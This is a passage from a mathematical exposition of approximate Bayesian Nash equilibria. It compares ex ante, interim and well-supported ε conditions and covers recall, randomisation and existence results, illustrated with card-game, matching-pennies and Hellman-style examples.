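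With infinitely many types, whether approximate equilibria exist can depend on the choice of condition. Simon and Tomkowicz (2017), in *A Bayesian Game without ε-equilibria*, note that under an ex ante ε, a player might gain as much as $B$ on a set of types with probability up to $\epsilon/B$. They compare such a set to a firewall, where foolish play can absorb difficulties that would otherwise spread through the game. They cite a two-player game by Ziv Hellman that has measurable ex ante ε-equilibria for every positive ε but no measurable interim ones once ε is small enough. (Measurable strategies are those regular enough for the expected utilities to make sense.) Jacobovic and Solan (2024), in *Bayesian games with nested information*, prove that this cannot happen if there are finitely many actions and payoffs and one player knows everything the other knows, as player 1 does in the card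 game.

### Gains for each policy in the mixture

A pair of mixed strategies is a **well-supported** ε-BNE if every policy in use is within ε of a best response:

$$\sigma_i(\pi_i) > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad U_i(\pi_i, \sigma_{-i}) \ge \max_{\pi_i'} U_i(\pi_i', \sigma_{-i}) - \epsilon.$$

The ex ante gain is the average shortfall of the policies in the mixture, weighted by their probabilities. So, as with types, a well-supported ε-BNE is also an ex ante ε-BNE, but an ex ante ε-BNE may contain a policy of probability $q$ that falls short by up to $\epsilon/q$.

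In the equal mixture, player 1 earns 0.5 from RR and 0.25 from RF, a difference of 0.25. Player 2 earns 0.25 less by passing than by meeting. The pair is therefore a well-supported ε-BNE only if ε is at least 0.25.

| Quantity | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante gain | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Largest gain at an observation | 0.25 (black card) | 1/6 (after a raise) |
| Largest shortfall of a policy in use | 0.25 (RF) | 0.25 (P) |

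Player 1's last two figures agree only because he gives each policy probability 1/2 and the card is black with probability 1/2. In general, neither condition implies the other. In the deck with one black card in 100, RF against P is a well-supported 0.02-BNE, since each player uses a single policy, but the interim gain on black is 2. The opposite happens in the even deck if player 2 always passes and player 1 plays RF with probability 0.01 and RR otherwise. Player 1's interim gain on black is then only 0.02, but RF earns him 0 and RR earns him 1, so he would gain 1 by switching from RF to RR.

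The strictest version combines the two and requires every action that a type plays with positive probability to be within ε of that type's best action. Folding on black yields 0.5 less than raising, so the equal mixture meets this version only if ε is at least 0.5.

One can turn an ex ante ε-BNE into a well-supported one at some cost in ε. Rubinstein (2015), in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium*, gives a procedure that he credits to Daskalakis and colleagues. For two players with utilities between 0 and 1, it works like this:

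1. Choose $k = 1 + 1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and remove every policy that falls short by more than $k\epsilon$. These policies have a total probability of at most $1/k$, because otherwise the average shortfall would exceed ε.
2. Scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. Allow for the effect on the other player, whose utilities shift slightly because the opponent's mixture has changed.

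The result is a well-supported equilibrium for $\epsilon + 5\sqrt{\epsilon}$. An ex ante ε of 0.0001 becomes about 0.05, which is about 500 times as large. The cutoff has to be generous enough to keep policies with a lot of weight, because removing them can increase a player's shortfall. If the card players dropped their worse policies, RF and P, that would leave RR against M, and player 1's shortfall would rise from 0.25 to 0.5.

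### Names that mean different things

Rubinstein uses "ε-Nash equilibrium" only for the well-supported condition, calls the weaker one "ε-approximate Nash equilibrium", and warns that other papers use different terms. For example, *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) uses "ε-Nash equilibrium" for the weaker condition. Rubinstein's "ε-approximate Bayesian Nash equilibrium" is an interim condition.

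Papers on Bayesian games vary just as much in what ε limits. *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* (2023) defines ε-BNE in terms of interim utility, while Rawat refers only to "expected utility". Jacobovic and Solan call the ex ante version a Harsanyi ε-equilibrium and the interim version a Bayesian ε-equilibrium.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues criticise a paper that used "well-supported" for interim equilibria in which each type plays a single action. But the usage has some logic, because if each type counts as a separate player, as Selten proposed, and plays only one action, its average shortfall equals its largest.

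The ex ante definition that Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues print compares a bidder's strategy only with strategies that use the same distribution of bids for every valuation. This has the same fault as testing only single actions, which wrongly accepts FF against M in the card game.

### The scale of the payoffs

Because ε is in the same units as utility, researchers who compare games usually rescale utilities to run from 0 to 1, which divides ε by the original range. Payoffs in the card game run from −2 to 2, a range of 4, so a gain of 0.125 becomes about 0.031. In one proof, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues build an auction with valuations up to 10, then divide all valuations and bids by 10, which also divides the ε for which their result holds by 10.

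The choice of range also matters. The expected utilities in the card game's table of policies run only from −0.5 to 1, and 0.125 is about 0.083 of that range. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* normalises the interim payoffs of each type and gives an algorithm that finds a 0.191-interim equilibrium when each type has two actions. To express this guarantee in dollars, one would have to undo the normalisation separately for each type.

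The conditions so far are additive, since they limit a difference. A relative condition limits a proportion. In Rubinstein's version, every policy in use must earn at least $1-\epsilon$ times what a best response earns. Changing dollars to cents does not affect this condition, but adding a constant to all utilities does. In the equal mixture, RF earns player 1 half as much as RR, so the relative ε is 0.5. If the house paid him an extra 2 dollars per game, RF would earn 2.25 and RR 2.5, and the relative ε would fall to 0.1, although his incentives would be the same.

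Relative conditions also require positive utilities. Player 2's best response in the equal mixture earns −0.25. A relative ε of 0.1 requires at least 90 percent of that utility, or −0.225, so even the best response would fail the test. When payoffs have mixed signs, gains and losses can nearly cancel, and a modest deviation gain can then be large relative to the very small expected utility. Rubinstein raises this objection to an earlier hardness result and avoids it by proving his own result for positive payoffs.

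Another way to avoid units is to use ranks. In *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024), each player $i$ plays one of the $k_i$ best actions against what the others do, a condition that depends only on the order of the payoffs. But a second-best action may be almost as good as the best or far worse. Player 2 in the card game has only two policies, so with $k_2 = 2$ she would satisfy the condition whatever she did.

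### Which deviations count

A deviation gain is a maximum over some set of policies. *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions* (2024) specifies this set in its definition, which compares a bidder's utility with the best utility available from the strategies in $\Sigma_i$. If the set leaves out policies with a longer memory, the maximum can miss a very large gain.

Suppose two people play 100 rounds of matching pennies, in which player 1 wins a dollar whenever the coins differ. Player 2 repeats the cycle heads, heads, tails, tails, starting at a random point in it. Player 1 tosses a fair coin every round. Each player's expected winnings are zero, and player 2 cannot gain by changing policy, since every policy has the same expected payoff against fair tosses.

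If we test player 1's gain using only policies that react to the coin player 2 showed in the previous round, the pair passes as an exact equilibrium. After either heads or tails, the next coin in the cycle is equally often heads and tails, so no such policy wins more than half the rounds on average. But each coin in the cycle is the opposite of the one two rounds earlier, so player 1 could win every round from the third on by copying the coin from two rounds before, which makes his true deviation gain 98 dollars.

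The same thing can happen if the test allows only policies that a given neural network architecture can represent, or only bids on a grid. For instance, *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning for Equilibrium Computation in Markets* estimates the largest interim gain by trying evenly spaced alternative bids, but the best bid may lie between two of them.

A restricted set is appropriate if the real players face the same restriction. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, study players who can draw strategies only from computationally bounded sets. If player 1 really could not remember two rounds back, it could not exploit player 2's cycle. ε is then correct for these players, but it does not measure how the same strategies would do against an opponent with a better memory.

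### Near-equilibria that look nothing like equilibria

The bids in the auction example were a fifth too high, but *Enabling First-Order Gradient-Based Learning* points out that a strategy with a negligible loss can be arbitrarily far from the actual equilibrium. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is the standard example. In each round, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. In the last round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Since both will defect in the last round regardless of what happened earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the start. In every exact equilibrium, both players defect in every round.

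Mailath and colleagues consider strategies in which both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect in every later round. For patient players, the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 1. If payoffs are discounted by a factor of $\delta$ per round, this gain is worth $\delta^N$ at the start of the game, where $N$ is the number of rounds before the last. With $\delta = 0.99$ and 501 rounds, that is about 0.0066. The strategies form an ε-equilibrium for this ε, and each player earns about 199 instead of 0.

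Roy Radner introduced this kind of equilibrium in 1980, in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, and considered it a plausible description of behaviour. His players are firms that choose how much to produce and settle for nearly optimal responses. If the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, a cartel can last for any given length of time. If the firms are numerous compared with the industry's lifetime, all equilibria are close to the competitive one. Here ε is the profit a firm is willing to forgo, and a firm might well forgo a slight gain in the last year rather than break up a profitable cartel.

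Mailath and colleagues object that such a gain may be small only because it is far in the future. A discount factor shrinks a late gain just as a small probability shrinks the gain of a rare type. They propose measuring each gain at the moment of the deviation. By this standard, defecting in the last round gains 1, and for any ε below 1 the only equilibrium is to defect throughout. Radner had considered a similar standard based on the average payoff per remaining round. With an ε of 0.01, players can then cooperate until about 100 rounds remain, because until then a gain of 1 adds less than 0.01 to the average.

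Another reason to use ε-equilibria, which doesn't depend on how people behave, is that analysts rarely know the payoffs exactly. If the payoffs of two games differ by at most $\eta$, every exact equilibrium of one is a $2\eta$-equilibrium of the other, since the current utility and the utility of the deviation can each shift by up to $\eta$. Mailath and colleagues therefore recommend ε-equilibria to analysts who want to be sure they don't miss any equilibrium of the real game.

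Mailath and colleagues prove that, in a fixed finite game, deterministic strategies that are nearly optimal after every history are exactly optimal after every history if ε is small enough. But how small ε must be depends on the game. In the 501-round example, full cooperation remains an approximate equilibrium until ε falls below 0.0066, and Radner could sustain cooperation for any ε by making the game longer.

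Zero-sum games don't allow such large differences in payoffs. If $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$ is an ε-BNE and $(\sigma_1^*, \sigma_2^*)$ is an exact equilibrium, then

$$U_1(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \ge U_1(\sigma_1^*, \sigma_2) - \epsilon \ge U_1(\sigma_1^*, \sigma_2^*) - \epsilon.$$

The first step is the definition of an ε-BNE. The second holds because $\sigma_2^*$ minimizes player 1's utility against $\sigma_1^*$. The same argument for player 2 gives the upper bound, so player 1's utility is within ε of its equilibrium value. In the card game, the equal mixture gives player 1 0.375, only about 0.042 above the equilibrium value of 1/3, even though he bluffs half the time instead of a third of the time.

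### Observations that play never reaches

The ex ante condition places no limit on what a player would do at an observation that play reaches with probability zero. Suppose player 2 in the card game has a third reply to a raise, and this reply costs each player 10 dollars. She plans to use it after any raise, so player 1 always folds. He cannot gain by raising on either colour, and her plan costs her nothing because she never carries it out. The pair is an exact equilibrium in the ex ante, interim and well-supported senses. But if player 1 did raise, player 2 would lose 10 dollars by following her plan and only 1 dollar by passing.

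Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Induced Self-Play for Stochastic Bayesian Games*, call this a non-credible threat and argue that it makes such equilibria hard to use in practice, because real players make mistakes. A positive ε also permits such threats at observations that play rarely reaches. If player 1 raised by accident once in 1,000 games, equally often on each colour, player 2 would lose only about a cent per game by carrying out the threat instead of meeting the raise.

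Stricter definitions require good play at every observation. They give each information set a belief, which is a probability distribution over the situations that the player cannot tell apart. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) describes the main ones. All of them require sequential rationality, meaning that no player can improve expected utility at any information set, given the belief there. Sequential rationality rules out the 10-dollar threat under any belief, because passing costs 1 whatever the card.

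In other cases, the answer depends on the belief. Without the third reply, player 2 should meet an unexpected raise if she thinks the card is black with probability above 1/4, and otherwise pass. Bayes' rule cannot supply this probability if player 1 never raises, and the definitions differ in what they allow:

- A weak sequential equilibrium applies Bayes' rule wherever play can arrive and allows any belief elsewhere.
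- A sequential equilibrium requires the beliefs to be limits of those that Bayes' rule would give if players chose every action with some small probability. Konicki and colleagues consider this condition unintuitive and hard to verify.
- A perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in the version by Giacomo Bonanno that they use, requires a single ranking of all histories by plausibility. An action that a player never chooses leads to a less plausible history, and a belief gives positive probability only to the most plausible histories in its information set.

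Konicki and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding perfect Bayesian equilibria of two-player games, with a proof of convergence for the zero-sum case.

Chen and colleagues define an approximate perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the ε-PBE, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy from any history onward. Their "ε-NE" applies the same limit only at histories that the players' strategies can reach, which is still stricter than the ex ante condition. They observe that programs trained by self-play get little practice at rarely visited decision points. Their method trains the last round first and works backwards, and starts each practice round from a random state and belief. They prove that it can find an ε-PBE in zero-sum games of finite length in which one player has a private type.

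Threats like the 10-dollar reply work only because they hurt both players, which is impossible in a zero-sum game. In such a game, each player's policy in an ε-BNE guarantees that player an average utility of at least the equilibrium value minus 2ε against every opponent policy, including those that lead to surprising observations. A player who plays badly at those observations still has this guarantee, but may fail to profit from the opponent's mistakes.

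## Mixing whole policies, randomising at each observation, and existence

In the exact equilibrium of the card game, player 1 draws RR with probability 1/3 and RF with probability 2/3 before the deal, then follows the policy he drew. He could play the same strategy by looking at his card first, then raising if it is red and raising with probability 1/3 if it is black. A behavioural policy draws an action at random in this way, separately at each observation. Let $\beta_i(a \mid h)$ be the probability that player $i$'s behavioural policy assigns to action $a$ at observation $h$.

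Behavioural policies are much shorter to write down than mixed strategies. Suppose that at each of three steps a player receives one of two signals and takes one of two actions. There are 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 histories of signals and own actions, so a behavioural policy needs 42 probabilities. Under a deterministic policy, the signals determine the player's past actions, so the policy only has to choose an action for each of the 14 signal histories. There are therefore $2^{14}$ = 16,384 deterministic policies, and a mixed strategy must assign a probability to each.

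### Kuhn's theorem

Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two ways of randomising are equivalent if the players have perfect recall. For every mixed strategy there is a behavioural policy that gives each possible course of play the same probability, whatever the opponent does, and the converse also holds, so the expected utilities are also equal. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) state perfect recall as the condition that a player must have made the same observations and taken the same actions, in the same order, before reaching any of the situations that the player cannot tell apart.

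To turn a behavioural policy into a mixed strategy, multiply the probabilities of the actions that each deterministic policy prescribes:

$$\sigma_i(\pi) = \prod_{h} \beta_i(\pi(h) \mid h).$$

If player 1 always raises on red and raises on black with probability 1/3, RR has probability 1 × 1/3 = 1/3 and RF has probability 1 × 2/3 = 2/3. FR and FF have probability zero because they fold on red.

For the opposite direction, call a policy compatible with a history $h$ if it would have chosen all the player's own actions in $h$. The behavioural policy then uses the share of the compatible policies that choose $a$ next:

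$$\beta_i(a \mid h) = \frac{\sum_{\pi \text{ compatible with } h,\ \pi(h)=a} \sigma_i(\pi)}{\sum_{\pi \text{ compatible with } h} \sigma_i(\pi)}.$$

Player 1 has taken no action before he sees his card, so all his policies are compatible with both colours. On black, only RR raises, so he raises with probability 1/3; on red, both RR and RF raise, so he raises with probability 1. If no policy in the mixture is compatible with $h$, the player never reaches $h$, and any action probabilities there will do.

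Hespanha and Prandini prove the equivalence for two-player games with several steps. The probability of a complete course of play is a product of three factors, one for chance and one for each player. If a player uses the behavioural policy above, that player's factor is a product of fractions, one per step. Each numerator equals the next step's denominator, because the next history adds only the action just taken and a new signal, and a signal cannot make a policy incompatible. The product therefore reduces to the total probability of the policies compatible with the whole sequence, which is the factor the mixed strategy contributes. This total is the sequence's realisation weight, used later as a variable in a linear program.

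The cancellation works only if histories include the player's own actions. A deterministic player could work out its past actions from its policy and past observations, but a player who randomises cannot. Hespanha and Prandini therefore let behavioural policies depend on past actions, and they warn that games in which a player moves several times may otherwise have no equilibrium.

Many mixed strategies can produce the same behavioural policy. Suppose player 1 raises with probability 1/2 on either colour. He could do this by drawing each of his four policies with probability 1/4, or by flipping a fair coin to choose between RR and FF, or between RF and FR. All three mixtures earn him 0 against M and 0.5 against P, because they differ only in how his action on red is correlated with his action on black, and he never holds both cards in the same game.

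An ε-BNE in mixed strategies therefore stays an ε-BNE, with the same ε, when both players convert to behavioural policies. The interim gains don't change either. But the ε needed for the well-supported condition can differ between mixtures that produce the same behaviour. If player 2 meets half the time, RF and FR each earn 0.25 less than the best response RR, so an equal mixture of these two meets the condition on player 1's side with an ε of 0.25. An equal mixture of RR and FF produces the same behaviour and the same ex ante gain of 0.25, but it needs an ε of 0.5 because FF earns 0.5 less than RR.

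### A player who forgets

In one zero-sum game, player 1 moves twice, choosing A or B each time. He gets the same observation both times, so he cannot tell whether he has already moved or what he chose. Player 2 guesses A or B without seeing his moves. Player 1 wins 1 from her if his two moves match each other and differ from her guess. Otherwise both players get 0.

Player 1 has two deterministic policies, "always A" and "always B". If he chooses between them with a fair coin, he wins half the time whatever player 2 guesses. If he instead uses a memoryless behavioural policy, choosing A with probability $p$ independently at each move, he wins with probability $(1-p)^2$ if she guesses A and $p^2$ if she guesses B. The smaller of these is at most 1/4, with equality at $p = 1/2$, so 1/4 is the most he can guarantee. At $p = 1/2$, his two moves differ half the time, and he then loses whatever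 she guesses.

This game has no equilibrium in memoryless behavioural policies, and not even a good approximate one. Let player 2 guess A with probability $q$. Player 1's expected utility is

$$u(p, q) = q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2.$$

By switching to "always B" or "always A", player 1 can get $q$ or $1-q$, and the larger of these is at least 1/2. By switching to the better guess, player 2 can hold him to the smaller of $(1-p)^2$ and $p^2$, which is at most 1/4. As in any zero-sum game, the current utility cancels when we add the two deviation gains:

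$$g_1 + g_2 = \max_{p'} u(p', q) - \min_{q'} u(p, q') \ge \tfrac12 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac14.$$

At least one gain is therefore 1/8 or more, so no ε-equilibrium exists for ε below 1/8. The true threshold is higher, since the sum equals 1/4 only at $p = q = 1/2$, where player 1's gain is 1/4 and player 2's is 0. The larger gain is smallest at $q = 1/2$ and $p = 1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$, where both gains equal $(\sqrt2 - 1)/2 \approx 0.207$, about a fifth of the range of payoffs.

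It doesn't help player 1 to know which move he is making. If he chooses A with probability $p_1$ at the first move and $p_2$ at the second, he guarantees the smaller of $p_1 p_2$ and $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$, which is again at most 1/4. Tewolde and colleagues study a game of this form, the "forgetful penalty shoot-out", adapted from one by Philipp Wichardt. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten her first choice, and she can shoot only if the two choices agree. If both players choose sides by flipping fair coins, she does better by always picking the same side. If either player favours one side, the other exploits it, as in matching pennies.

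The problem would disappear if the player remembered its first move. The conversion formula turns the fair mixture of "always A" and "always B" into a behavioural policy that tosses a coin at the first move and then repeats the result, so the policy has to act differently after A than after B. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives a related sufficient condition for forgetful games in general. If the game with the player's memory restored has an equilibrium that behaves identically wherever forgetting would merge two situations, that equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the forgetful game. Some forgetful games fail this condition but still have an equilibrium.

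Without perfect recall, behavioural policies can also do better than every mixture of deterministic ones. In an example from *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026), an absent-minded taxi driver passes two junctions that he cannot tell apart. Turning at the first is worth 0, turning at the second is worth 4, and going straight on at both is worth 1. A deterministic policy can only turn at the first or never turn, so no mixture of the two earns more than 1. If the driver goes straight on with probability $x$ at each junction, his expected utility is

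$$x^2 + 4x(1-x),$$

which reaches 4/3 at $x = 2/3$.

The squares in these formulas cause the trouble. With perfect recall, a player's expected utility is linear in the mixing probabilities, so a mixture of two best responses is also a best response. Proofs that equilibria exist depend on this property, which fails in the guessing game. If player 2 guesses with a fair coin, $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ are both best responses for player 1, but every $p$ between them is worse.

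### Policies that use only the current observation

A program that chooses each action using only the current observation and a new random number has a memoryless behavioural policy. A search for an equilibrium among pairs of such programs may fail because no such pair is an equilibrium. One remedy is to add past signals and actions to the observation. Another is to draw a whole program at random before play and use it throughout, as in the definition of ε-BNE. In the guessing game, the second remedy requires player 1 to store a single random bit.

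*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* and Tewolde and colleagues both object to the second remedy because a player who can stick to a policy drawn earlier has a kind of memory. The objection is strong for a person who forgets, but weaker for software, which can easily store one number for the length of a game even if its policy ignores the history. Tewolde and colleagues treat a team whose members act separately without communicating as one forgetful player. The objection is weaker for such a team too, because its members could agree on a random plan before they separate.

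The taxi driver example shows that mixing deterministic memoryless policies may not be enough either, because the best policy there randomises at each observation. The safest choice is a mixture over behavioural policies, which allows both kinds of randomness.

Designers sometimes make players forget on purpose. According to Tewolde and colleagues, the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em poker used simplified models of the game in which players forget unimportant details of the past, which left more computing capacity for modelling the present in detail. The simplified game may, however, have no equilibrium in behavioural policies. Tewolde and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is computationally hard, including for two-player zero-sum games in which only one player forgets.

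### Finitely many policies

If each player has finitely many deterministic policies, Nash's theorem guarantees at least one exact equilibrium in mixed strategies. His 1951 proof uses a rule that shifts probability toward policies that do better than the current mixture. Let

$$\varphi_i(\pi) = \max\big(0,\; U_i(\pi, \sigma_{-i}) - U_i(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)\big)$$

be the amount by which policy $\pi$ beats player $i$'s current mixture. The rule replaces each probability by

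$$\sigma_i'(\pi) = \frac{\sigma_i(\pi) + \varphi_i(\pi)}{1 + \sum_{\pi'} \varphi_i(\pi')}.$$

This is a continuous map from the set of pairs of mixed strategies to itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves at least one pair unchanged. In that pair, each player gives positive probability to some policy that does no better than the player's average, so its $\varphi$ is zero. That policy's probability can stay the same only if the denominator is 1, so no policy does better than the mixture. The pair is therefore an equilibrium.

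The rule proves that an equilibrium exists but does not reliably find it. In the card game, if player 1 mixes RR and RF equally and player 2 mixes M and P equally, RR and M each gain 0.125, so the rule raises the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.625/1.125, or about 0.556. This moves player 2 closer to her equilibrium probability of 2/3 for M, but moves player 1 further from his equilibrium probability of 1/3 for RR.

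The theorem covers every Bayesian game with finitely many types and actions, as Harsanyi noted in 1967, and every POSG that meets the earlier definition, which requires finite sets and a finite horizon. By Kuhn's theorem, these games also have an equilibrium in behavioural policies. Hespanha and Prandini use the same two steps in their existence proof. The set of deterministic policies with limited memory is also finite, so an equilibrium in mixtures of them exists if players can deviate only to policies in that set.

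### Infinitely many policies

Players can have infinitely many policies, because bids, prices and valuations can often take any value in an interval and some games have no last round. Irving Glicksberg extended Nash's theorem to infinite sets of policies in 1952. A mixed equilibrium exists if both players' policy sets are compact and both utilities are continuous in the pair of policies. Roughly, a set is compact if it contains the limits of its sequences and, for any tolerance, finitely many of its policies come within that tolerance of all the others.

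We can sketch why this is true using approximate equilibria. Suppose we choose finitely many policies for each player such that replacing any policy with the nearest chosen one changes utilities by at most ε. By Nash's theorem, the game with only these policies has an exact equilibrium. This is an ε-equilibrium of the full game, since deviating to any other policy gains at most ε. As ε goes to 0, a subsequence of these equilibria converges to an exact equilibrium of the full game.

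In the guessing game, the memoryless behavioural policies correspond to the values of $p$ from 0 to 1. This set is compact and the utility is continuous in $p$ and $q$, so by Glicksberg's theorem there is an equilibrium in which player 1 draws $p$ at random before play. He chooses $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ with probability 1/2 each, which is the same mixture of "always A" and "always B" as before.

Without compactness, an ε-equilibrium may not exist. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the one with the larger number wins a dollar from the other. Against any mixed strategy, a player can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by naming a large enough number, and so can get a utility arbitrarily close to 1. If player 1 currently gets $u$, player 2 gets $-u$, so player 1 can gain arbitrarily close to $1-u$ by deviating, and player 2 arbitrarily close to $1+u$. One of these is at least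 1, so the game has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

A game from Hugh Everett's 1957 paper *Recursive Games* shows why continuity matters. Player 1 hides a penny with heads or tails up, and player 2 guesses which. If she is right, she wins the penny and the game ends. If she wrongly guesses heads, the game ends and she gets nothing. If she wrongly guesses tails, they play another round. If play never ends, both get zero.

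Player 2 can win with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ by guessing heads with a small probability ε in every round. If player 1 hides tails in some round, she wins then with probability $1-\epsilon$. If he always hides heads, she will eventually guess heads and win. But she has no strategy that guarantees a win:

- If she never guesses heads, player 1 can hide heads forever, and she gets zero.
- If she does guess heads with positive probability in some round, player 1 can hide heads until the first such round and tails in that round, and she may lose.

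In an exact equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each player's strategy guarantees the value of the game. The value here is 1, because player 2 can guarantee a payoff as close to 1 as she likes, but none of her strategies guarantees 1 itself, so no exact equilibrium exists. If she guesses heads with probability $\epsilon$ in every round, her payoff is between $1-\epsilon$ and 1 whatever player 1 does. Neither player can then gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing strategy, so the result is an $\epsilon$-equilibrium.

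The discontinuity is at ε = 0. When player 1 always hides heads, player 2 wins with probability 1 for every positive ε but gets nothing if ε is zero. The problem disappears if the game stops after $N$ rounds, with player 2 getting nothing if she has not won by then. Let $v_n$ be the value with $n$ rounds left. If player 2 guesses heads with probability $h$, she gets $1-h$ when the penny shows tails and $h + (1-h)v_{n-1}$ when it shows heads. She does best to make these equal, which gives

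$$v_n = \frac{1}{2 - v_{n-1}}, \qquad v_0 = 0, \qquad \text{so} \quad v_n = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

With 9 rounds left, she guesses heads with probability 1/10 and wins with probability 9/10. Each finite version has an exact equilibrium, and her strategy from the $N$-round version guarantees her a winning probability of $N/(N+1)$ in the endless game too. Discounting also restores an exact equilibrium. If a penny loses 1 percent of its value with each round of delay, the game is worth about 0.91 to her.

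### Continuous types

When types are continuous, a deterministic policy is a function on an interval, and the set of such functions is too large for Glicksberg's theorem to apply directly. In 1985, Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber solved this problem for a wide class of Bayesian games by describing a player's strategy as the joint distribution of the player's type and action, which they called a distributional strategy. They proved that an ex ante equilibrium in such strategies exists if the action sets are compact, the payoffs are continuous in the actions, and the common prior satisfies a condition called absolute continuity of information.

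This condition compares the true prior with independent draws of the two types, each from its marginal distribution under that prior. Any set of type pairs that has probability zero under the independent draws must also have probability zero under the true prior. The condition always holds if the types are independent or if there are only countably many of them. It fails if both players observe the same number $x$, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, because the two types are then always equal, while two independent draws would be equal with probability zero.

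Suppose that both players see this $x$ and want to choose the same action, heads or tails. Let each choose heads if the $n$-th binary digit of $x$ is 0 and tails otherwise. They match for every $n$. As $n$ grows, each player's choice switches ever faster as $x$ changes, and in the limit it looks like a fair coin toss independent of $x$. Two independent fair coins match only half the time. The players' utilities therefore do not converge to their utilities under the limit strategies, and the continuity that existence proofs rely on is lost. Jacobovic and Solan meet the same obstacle when they consider turning ever better approximate equilibria into an exact one, because the limit may require the players to correlate their actions.

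Absolute continuity prevents this by letting us treat correlated types as independent and adjust the payoffs to compensate. In the earlier example with types $a$ and $b$, the pairs $(a,a)$, $(a,b)$ and $(b,b)$ each had probability 1/3. Player 1 has type $a$ with probability 2/3, and player 2 has type $a$ with probability 1/3. If chance drew the types independently, these three pairs would have probabilities 2/9, 4/9 and 2/9, and $(b,a)$ would have 1/9. Multiplying the payoffs for these four pairs by 1.5, 0.75, 1.5 and 0 restores every expected utility. With continuous types, absolute continuity ensures that such multipliers exist.

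Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, use this device to do without the common prior. They require a single distribution, under which the players' types are independent, such that every event with probability zero under it also has probability zero under each type's beliefs. In one of their examples, a player of type $t_i$ believes that the other player's type is normally distributed around $r t_i$ with variance $\sigma_i^2$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. No common prior can produce these beliefs if the two variances differ, but the requirement still holds. If the payoffs are also continuous in the actions and satisfy a mild bound, an equilibrium exists in which every type, not just almost every type, plays a best response.

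Absolute continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an equilibrium to exist. For example, if both players see the same $x$, they can play an equilibrium of whichever game $x$ describes. More generally, equilibria exist in two-player games with nested information, where one player knows everything the other knows. Jacobovic and Solan prove that for any number of players with nested information and compact sets of actions, an ex ante ε-equilibrium exists for every positive ε. They credit the exact version of the two-player result to Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White.

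For two players, their proof rounds player 1's beliefs about the payoffs to a finite list, then rounds player 2's beliefs about the payoffs and about player 1's rounded beliefs in the same way. No further levels of belief are needed, because player 1 already knows what player 2 knows. The rounded game has finitely many types, so it has an exact equilibrium, which is an approximate equilibrium of the original game.

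### Bayesian games without approximate equilibria

Robert Simon showed in 2003 that existence can fail even when every player has finitely many actions. His game has three players and a continuum of states, and it has no equilibrium in measurable strategies. It does have ε-equilibria for every positive ε, so it remained possible that approximate equilibria always exist. Hellman (2012), in *A Game with No Bayesian Approximate Equilibria*, showed that they can fail to exist under the interim condition, using a game with only two players and two actions, U and D.

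A state in Hellman's game consists of a stage number $n$ and an infinite sequence of digits $x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots$, each 1 or −1. Stage $n$ has probability $1/2^n$, and fair coin tosses determine the digits. Each state has a next state, with stage $n+1$ and the same digits without the first, $x_1, x_2, \ldots$.

One player's payoff depends on the odd-numbered stages only and the other's on the even-numbered ones. Each type has one state in which its own payoff is at stake. But it cannot tell this state from the two that lead to it, one beginning with an extra 1 and the other with an extra −1, and it considers all three equally likely. In those two earlier states, the opponent's payoff is at stake. A type's action therefore affects its own payoff in one state and the opponent's in two others. With suitably scaled payoffs, a type's expected utility depends on its digit $x_0$ and on what the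 opponent does in the next state:

| First digit | Own action | Opponent plays U in the next state | Opponent plays D in the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | D | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| −1 | U | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −1 | D | 1 | 0 |

If the opponent's action is certain, a type with first digit 1 should copy it, and a type with first digit −1 should do the opposite. But the opponent's action in the next state depends on what the first player does in the state after that, and so on without end. Hellman adapted this structure from a game by Yehuda Levy with an endless line of players, each of whom acts when young and has to anticipate what the next player will do.

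Hellman derives non-existence from Levy's result, but we can also see it directly. Suppose there is a measurable interim ε-BNE with ε = 0.01. We call a type undecided if it plays U with probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

1. Take two types that differ only in their first digit, and let $q$ be the probability of U in their common next state. The type with digit 1 gains $q - 0.3$ by playing U rather than D, and the type with digit −1 gains $0.7 - q$. At least one of these differences is 0.2 or more in size. A type with that much at stake can play its worse action with probability at most 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, so it is not undecided.
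2. If the type in the next state is not undecided, $q$ is below 0.1 or above 0.9, both differences are at least 0.2 in size, and neither of the two types is undecided. The share of undecided types at any stage is therefore at most half the share at the next stage, a quarter of the share at the stage after that, and so on. It must be zero.
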